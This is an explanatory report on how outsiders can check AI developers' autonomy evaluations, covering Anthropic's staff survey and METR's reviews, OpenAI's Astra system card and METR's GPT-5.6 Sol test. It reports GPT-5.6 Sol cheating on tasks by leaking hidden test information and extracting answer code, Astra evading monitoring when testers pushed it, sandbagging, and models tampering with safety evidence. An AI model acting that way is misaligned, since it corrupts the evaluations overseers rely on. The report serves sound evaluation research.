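# Checking the accuracy of frontier AI developers' self-reported autonomy evaluations

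## What developers report about autonomy, and what checking it means

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model before releasing it. Some of these tests measure autonomy, which is how far a model can carry out a long task without human help, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. To evaluate autonomy, developers give the model such a task and score the outcome. The task is often AI research, because developers want to know, and worry about, whether their models can do AI developers' own work. The companies run these evaluations on their own models and publish the results themselves, so customers, governments and others need a way to check whether the results are right.

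OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results and safeguards, covers five evaluations of AI research ability. In one of them, NanoGPT, the model gets a single data-center chip and a program that trains a small language model, and has to make the training reach a set quality sooner. The score is the share of the original training time that the model saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, making it about 3.6 times as fast as the original program. Another evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

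### Why safety frameworks cover autonomy

The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

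Autonomy is on the list because of two dangers. The first is automated AI research. If models do the work of AI researchers, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can find and contain their risks. The second is loss of control, where a model pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people running it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the framework of the company that makes Claude, also has a threshold for loss of control, which covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Anyone checking a developer's evidence should therefore keep in mind that the model might have tampered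 with it.

Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, in force since July 2026) counts the threshold for automated research as crossed in either of two cases. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles its pace, making two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain, and a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

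OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of what it calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still applied its levels to Astra in September.

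Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version in METR's comparison, includes such levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

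These thresholds are very different. A good assistant for every researcher is far less than a replacement for all of them, so readers can't assume that "below the threshold" means the same thing in two companies' documents. None of the thresholds is a test score, and no one can give a model the work of an entire research staff and grade the result. Each company therefore has to argue from things it can observe, such as test scores, the pace of its own progress, or surveys of its staff.

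Under its framework, OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests will count as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It calls these scores "indicative thresholds". Staff compile the test results into an internal report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. Using what the framework calls holistic judgment, the group either decides whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the company publishes a summary in the system card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are written arguments about how much risk its models pose. A report may cover several models, and Anthropic redacts some passages.

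These company documents also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and to comply with it.

### The time horizon

A score of 78% on one company's private test cannot be compared with anything outside that test. To allow such comparisons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

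They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds' work (which of these files is a shell script?) to about 30 hours'. To find the lengths, they timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in all. Then they set AI models the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability *P* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*:

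*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

The fit gives two numbers for each model, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the fit uses the logarithm of task length, going from ten minutes to twenty lowers the model's log-odds of success by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

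Take a model with *h* = 50 minutes and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 50 minutes. For the 80% horizon, rearrange the formula so that the log-odds of success stand alone:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

With *P* = 0.8, the left side is ln 4, about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so 50 minutes has to be halved 2.31 times. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 10 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 12% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

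The 50-minute horizon is roughly what Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The slope is chosen to match their finding that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% ones. With a flatter slope of 0.4, the 50% horizon would stay at 50 minutes, but the 80% horizon would drop to four and a half minutes. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised, but a headline figure doesn't show it.

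The horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure task length. On problems from METR's own code, which the team also gave to models, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The same model could therefore look several times more capable when measured against the contractors' times than against the maintainers'. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, those with more of the disorder found in real work. And a suite eventually runs out of tasks that the best models fail, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

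### Measurements, inferences, process claims and risk claims

A developer's statements about autonomy come in four kinds, which call for different evidence.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% on the research debugging evaluation is a measurement, so checking it would mean rerunning the test or going through the logs. The score corresponds to 32 successes out of 41, so a single bug changes it by more than two points. If one treats the 41 bugs as a random sample of the bugs that turn up in research, the 95% range for the model's true success rate is about 63% to 88%. The bugs come from OpenAI's private research, so nobody can repeat the measurement without OpenAI's help.

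OpenAI also places this score below its indicative threshold for High capability, which is an inference. A reader can accept the score and still dispute the inference, because it depends on where OpenAI set the threshold and on whether debugging adequately represents the full range of a research engineer's work. Such thresholds can be tentative. For three of the new biology tests on the same card, OpenAI calls its indicative thresholds preliminary and difficult to set, and says it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

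A process claim describes how testing was done, such as "we tested the final model, and outsiders tested it too". OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, evaluated pre-release checkpoints of Astra, which are saved versions that may differ from the released model. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Correspondence and test records could confirm both claims. Neither test is evidence about the debugging score, though a reader who remembers only that "outsiders tested Astra" may well assume otherwise.

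Developers also make risk claims, such as "catastrophic risk from our models is low". Anthropic has committed to giving an overall assessment of this kind in its risk reports, and OpenAI's leadership made a comparable judgment when it found Astra's safeguards sufficient for a public launch. A risk claim depends on all the other claims, about scores, thresholds and testing procedures, and on assumptions about who might misuse a model and whether monitoring would catch the misuse. Checking it therefore requires someone to read the whole argument and look for the weak step, because rerunning a test can't settle it.

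### Why a developer might understate or overstate

A developer has motives to shade the truth in both directions.

Crossing a threshold can restrict or delay a developer's work. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in self-improvement requires tighter security, and one that reaches Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, Constantin reports. Later that year, OpenAI's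 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet the company's safety standards. A company avoids such restrictions and delays if its test result falls just below the threshold. None of this shows that OpenAI has skewed a result, and its declaration that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity is some evidence against that.

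The pressure to find a model just short of a threshold varies with the developer's framework. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In the current version, Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry. Its commitments at the automated-research threshold include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. These are burdensome, but much less so than a pause, so the pressure should be weaker too.

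Meanwhile, developers can attract customers by presenting their models as capable. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) records the slogan OpenAI used to launch Astra. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine as capable as people across most kinds of work. Five days after the system card came out, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported the company's statement that AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

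Three days of agent work per researcher day sounds like at least one good assistant for each researcher, which would suggest that Astra meets the High threshold, yet OpenAI put it below the indicative score for High on the debugging test. Both statements can be true, because a "day's work" might consist of routine jobs that no one would give a mid-career engineer, and debugging is only one skill. Anthropic also points out in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Still, a reader cannot reconcile the two statements without knowing how OpenAI counts a day's work, and a checker who looks only for hidden ability would not find that out.

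### Four ways a report can mislead

A report may misstate a result. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Nothing suggests bad faith, but until the correction, readers had no way to tell which numbers in the card were wrong.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, even when every reported score is correct. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, extra training on similar tasks, getting around the model's refusals, and building software around the model so that it can use tools and retry.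 Leaving some of these out lowers the score. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% once OpenAI adjusted for the questions Astra refused to answer. OpenAI sensibly treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but readers can easily mistake a reported score for the model's limit.

The model may be underperforming on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it was able to do this without being detected. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts and tools on the same tasks they use for scoring, so the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

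Some tests may not measure what their names suggest. OpenAI retired one of its older research evaluations, OPQA, partly because a review found problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, so scores understated models' abilities. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, probably overstated them. Astra got full marks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI disclosed this and warned that the scores may be inflated. Cheating can also make scores unreliable, as METR's work with GPT-5.6 Sol showed. OpenAI also concedes that NanoGPT, with its small training setup, does not show whether a model could design and run training at the frontier. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports OpenAI's view that it is getting harder to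 determine exactly how capable a model is, because a system can beat people in some areas and be hard to evaluate in others.

Finally, a developer's conclusion may go further than the evidence supports, even if the numbers are right, the elicitation strong and the test sound. The classic case is moving from "we saw no failures" to "the model is reliable". Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning against this inference to the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, a critic argues that several of the card's claims about what Astra cannot do remain unjustified. The dispute concerns alignment, but the same mistake is easy to make with autonomy evaluations. For example, a score below the threshold on one debugging test does not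 establish that a model falls short of a good research engineer.

Of the four faults, only misstating a result requires a false statement. A developer can do too little to elicit a model's capabilities, choose a poor test or reason badly without saying anything false in its report.

### The checks open to outsiders

The AI Security Institute sees independent testing as a source of verification for companies' claims, while thinking the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Testing is one of several checks available:

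- An external evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer, can run its own tests on the model, provided it gets enough access and time.
- It can instead review the developer's evidence, including material the public never sees, and judge whether the conclusions follow.
- It can place people inside the company for a while, where they can watch how the models behave and how staff use them.
- Anyone at all can compare public documents, holding a system card against the framework it is supposed to follow or against what the company told the press.
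- An auditor can trace a reported result back through the records to the model and the test run that produced it.
- Governments can penalize false statements, which gives a developer reason to get its facts right before anyone checks, but a penalty of that kind does not obviously reach a true score from a badly elicited model.

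## Anthropic's staff survey and METR's reviews of its risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models pose a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this part of the report between March and May and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". This is the clearest case so far of an outsider finding an error in a developer's own autonomy results.

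Most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were saturated, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. A score on a saturated test shows that the model is at least that good, but not how much better it might be. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic treats as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Because most of its tests were saturated, Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of the opinions of 16 of its own staff.

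The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software built around it). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic gave the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." SmarterX reported much the same.

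### The missing answer

Eleven of the 16 chose "unlikely" straight away. The other five gave different answers, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. The company then contacted those five by direct message. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anyone reading this would assume that all five had changed their answers to "unlikely".

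However, Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well have been right, but that still meant the person had not answered the question, so METR judged the published sentence inaccurate. It suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

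The error was small, one answer out of 16, but nobody could have found it by reading the system card or the risk report. METR received only summaries of the follow-ups, not the original messages, and knew about the missing answer because Anthropic told it. If Anthropic had misdescribed one of the other four conversations, METR would probably not have noticed. METR had acknowledged this kind of limit after its first review of an Anthropic report, in October 2025. It wrote that it had taken many of the company's answers on good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

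Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, not with the eleven whose answers implied less. If any of the eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, their answers went uncorrected. METR adds that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard.

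The form's wording could also bias answers in the same direction. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards under the policy Anthropic had at the time. Its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether to rule that level "out or in". The key question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities of a drop-in L4 "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so respondents read the expected answer before giving their own. METR thought it plausible that this wording led some of them to understate what the model could do.

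### What 16 answers of "under 50%" rule out

Suppose all 16 people had directly answered "unlikely", as Anthropic's sentence implied. If they were honest, their answers would show that each of them put the chance of a drop-in researcher below 50%, but not how far below. The result would be the same whether they all thought the chance was one in a thousand or 45%, so they could all have thought it uncomfortably high.

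A bigger survey would not have narrowed the range. Even with 1,600 answers of "under 50%", it would still run from zero to 50%, because the answer itself covers everything between those values.

The answers also can't be multiplied together, because all 16 people are estimating the chance of the same event. If that chance is 45%, it stays at 45% however many people say so. Multiplying 16 chances of less than one half, which gives a result below (1/2)^16, or about one in 65,000, would be right for 16 independent events that all had to happen.

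This matters because Anthropic wanted to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that the model can replace researchers, and *c* the probability of a catastrophe if it can. The risk through this route is then

risk = *p* × *c*

If *p* is 45%, then *c* has to be below about 2.2% to bring the risk under 1%. Anthropic based its case on the model's capabilities, meaning *p*, but the survey answers were consistent with a *p* of almost one half. METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting respondents write in any percentage. With sixteen answers of "under 1%", readers would have known that the staff thought *p* was tiny, even if they doubted the staff's judgment.

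The number of respondents does matter for estimating how common an opinion is among Anthropic's researchers. If the 16 were a random sample and none dissented, up to about 17% of all the researchers could still dissent at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.83^16 is about 0.05. In the first round of answers, five of the 16 dissented, which gives a 95% range of about 11% to 59%. The follow-ups thus lowered the estimated share of researchers who did not call the replacement unlikely from perhaps a third to perhaps zero.

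A rough calculation shows how much of the evidence came from those follow-ups. Suppose that 80% of staff would tick "unlikely" if the model really fell short, and that 50% would tick it even if the model could do the job. Each "unlikely" then favors the view that the model falls short by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Each other answer favors the opposite view by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 to 1. If the answers are independent, the first round gives

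1.6^11 / 2.5^5 ≈ 1.8

which is hardly evidence at all. Sixteen answers of "unlikely" would give 1.6^16, or about 1,800 to 1. Leaving out the person who never answered brings this down to about 1,150 to 1.

The 80% and 50% are invented, and the answers surely weren't independent, since colleagues share information and all read the same leading title. An answer given in a follow-up conversation also deserves less weight than a first answer, for the reason METR gave. Still, under almost any such assumptions, the follow-ups matter far more than the miscount. METR, which graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, graded the miscount as significant and the follow-ups as minor. Those grades make sense for judging whether Anthropic described its evidence correctly, but the follow-ups should probably rank above the miscount for someone who wants to know how much the survey proves.

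METR also doubts that people's survey answers about AI's effect on their own work are well calibrated, especially when they have to guess the upper limit of a model they have barely used. It bases this on its experience running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. SmarterX reports that the same 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with an average of 152%. Some of that spread may be real because their jobs differ, but the highest estimate is 23 times the lowest, so they are probably not all right.

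### From entry-level researchers to catastrophe

Even a perfect survey would have supported only the first step of Anthropic's argument, that Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. The company inferred from this that the model could not fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other fields, reasoning that a model that could not automate AI research could not automate, say, weapons research either. It therefore concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research in any field was very low.

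METR thought the proxy claim was likely correct, but wanted an argument for it. For example, Anthropic could have compared the model with human experts in several dangerous fields to see whether automation shows up first in AI research. METR did not look into this deeply because it lacks expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR's other, more fundamental objection is that a model could fall well short of full automation and still be dangerous. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed all the results, people would still choose the direction of the research, so the model would not have replaced the research staff. Yet progress might become enormously faster, which is the danger Anthropic was worried about. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Anthropic's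 current threshold could catch this case because it includes a test for whether the pace of progress has doubled.

### Why METR agreed anyway

Despite this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. But it said that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate to establish this, and that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence to go on.

Two pieces of outside evidence persuaded METR: its own tests of Opus 4.6, including a measurement of the model's time horizon, and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating research in a dangerous field. The survey question was about the next three months, which had roughly passed by the time METR published, so METR was in effect checking a forecast after the event.

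It is easy to pass over this verdict as a quibble, since both parties ended up in the same place. But whether a conclusion is true and whether the evidence for it is adequate are separate matters. One way to test the evidence is to ask whether it would have looked different had the conclusion been false. Imagine that Opus 4.6 had a 40% chance of becoming a drop-in researcher and that the staff judged this perfectly. All 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR's evidence does better by this standard. A model that could replace researchers would probably have done much better on METR's tasks, and some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. (An AI company that had secretly automated its own staff would have reasons to keep quiet, so the silence of the public is weaker evidence there.)

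Anthropic, though, had to judge the risk in February, before anyone had evidence from months of public use. That evidence never becomes available for a model that a company uses only internally. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and noted that it did not extend to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who applied the method to a stronger model would have been relying on the survey without the outside evidence that made up for its weaknesses.

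Anthropic could also have published a stronger case. In correspondence, it gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model, results on an index combining many benchmark scores, and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. This material meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but METR still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient its training methods are becoming and how much it spends on different research inputs.

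An outsider could reach something like METR's verdict from public documents alone. In February, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing level of safeguards, but that its evaluation process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for a future Opus 5. A reader relying on public documents could not have known about the missing answer or the survey's wording, because both were in material that Anthropic had shared only privately.

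### Two versions of one review

METR began its review on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions and an account of the follow-ups. The team could discuss these with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. It sent two finished versions on April 27 and published both on May 8.

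The original version covers the risk report as it stood on April 27, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, clarifying that one respondent never gave an answer below 50% and adding the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to scaffolding. Leaving out "modest" slightly overstated the result, because claiming that a model will fall short with any scaffolding is stronger than claiming that it will fall short with modest improvements.

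In the updated version, METR dropped both objections, so it no longer had any complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence. Its verdict on the argument stayed the same. METR recommends reading the original, which is sensible because the updated version assesses a document that Anthropic had not yet published. The updated version's summary reports "no issues" with the presentation of the evidence and mentions the expected correction only in a footnote.

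On its page for the two reviews, METR describes the corrections as expected but does not say that Anthropic has made them. METR promised another review if anything in the revised report materially changed its opinions.

Anthropic had considerable power over what METR could publish. The two organizations had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read the reviews before publication so that it could remove sensitive information, though it removed nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR described this right as a feature of a process still in its pilot stage and wanted it restricted to redactions. The one safeguard was that Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way. If Anthropic had vetoed a review, the public would have known that it was missing, but not what was in it.

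### The reviews before and after

METR's earlier reviews dealt with a different danger, which Anthropic calls sabotage. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and presented the report as practice for possible later obligations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 together with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read the unredacted report, received written answers to its questions and interviewed staff. It agreed with the report's estimate of the risk.

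In March 2026 METR published a review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, again in two versions, one for the report of February 11 and one for a revised document it had received on March 3. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. Its conclusion relied partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR relied on post-release evidence again in May.

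METR agreed more hesitantly with Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

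Their reason for agreeing is that the model can't do much harm even if its safeguards fail, and that holds only until a more capable model replaces it. This reasoning also makes the finding on misalignment depend on the capability tests, which saturate. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The first of the eight claims in the report's argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

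This review used much less material than the one in May. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again held a veto and again redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

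On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Six months before, METR had agreed that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research. An early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low, so a finding of low risk does not show that a model is below the threshold. The commitments Anthropic attaches to the threshold depend on when it is crossed, and a reviewer who checked only the overall level of risk would not notice if the company recognized the crossing late.

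### Anthropic's replies and what readers can check

Anthropic did not dispute the substance of METR's findings in the public exchanges. It defended its reading of the one unclear survey response, and METR expected it to correct the wording. Earlier, when Anthropic first described the follow-ups, it wrote that it expected assessments like this to become substantially more ambiguous.

Anthropic replied at more length in November, when METR published its review alongside *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of research speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from that study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the statement of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions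 matched his own, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

That is a serious argument, but it has a drawback for readers. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made the case for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She concedes that outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but argues that they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. This applies to METR too, since critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is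 increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how far it can check a company whose cooperation it needs.

The May review does well by Cotra's standard. METR had less access than in the autumn, but it could publish the survey's title, the label on the table and the lowest available answer, so readers can judge for themselves whether its criticisms are fair and which flaw matters most.

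Cotra also argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to verify or disprove. Anthropic's claim about the survey was an exception because it was a specific statement about 16 people, and a single missing answer was enough to show that it was wrong. METR could not check "very low risk" in this way and could only ask what evidence supported it. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its research speed in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

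## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the access and time outside evaluators get

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports dealt mostly with evidence that Anthropic had gathered. In June 2026 METR published an evaluation it had run itself on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR tested the model before its release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. It had good access by the standards of the field but still could not produce a measurement it trusted.

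OpenAI gave METR five things:

- the final checkpoint, so that METR was not testing an unfinished version
- a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards
- the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer and which developers often hide or summarize
- a guide for outside testers to setting up Codex, the software through which OpenAI's models work as coding agents
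- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had first used in a company-wide risk assessment

METR then ran Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run each task in the main suite six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like cheating, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores.

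METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

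METR normally marks runs in which the model cheats as failures. Under that rule, Sol's 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating runs count as successes, the estimate is above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If METR drops those runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

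Relabeling runs changes the curve that METR fits to them, which changes the time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the cheating runs are excluded. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, those rates give 50% horizons of about 10, 43 and 22 hours, even though the model's behavior is the same in all three cases.

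Sol's estimates are much further apart than that, with the highest at least 24 times the lowest, probably because METR also fits the slope. If cheating counts as success, Sol passes so many of the longest tasks that its success rate barely drops across the suite's range of task lengths. The fitted curve then reaches 50% far beyond the longest task, where METR has no data.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Marking cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. Marking it as success gives the model credit for days of engineering when it only found the answer. A model probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard, so dropping the runs with cheating would make it look better than it is. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for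 several of the informative long tasks.

All three figures also depend on METR's ability to spot cheating. An undetected cheat counts as an honest success in each of them, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model may cheat because OpenAI trained it to be more persistent, and it sometimes broke the rules to keep pursuing a task.

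Cheating had also distorted METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, though by much less. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first measured a horizon of roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. A figure uncertain by a factor of two is still informative, but METR did not consider any of its numbers for Sol a robust measurement.

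### Too few long tasks

METR would have had trouble measuring Sol with its current suite even if the model had never cheated. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do, and the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. When METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could only establish that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

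Running each of those five tasks six times gives less information than running 30 different tasks once, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So the 30 runs are closer to five observations than to 30. If a model can do three of the five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that length is about 15% to 95%.

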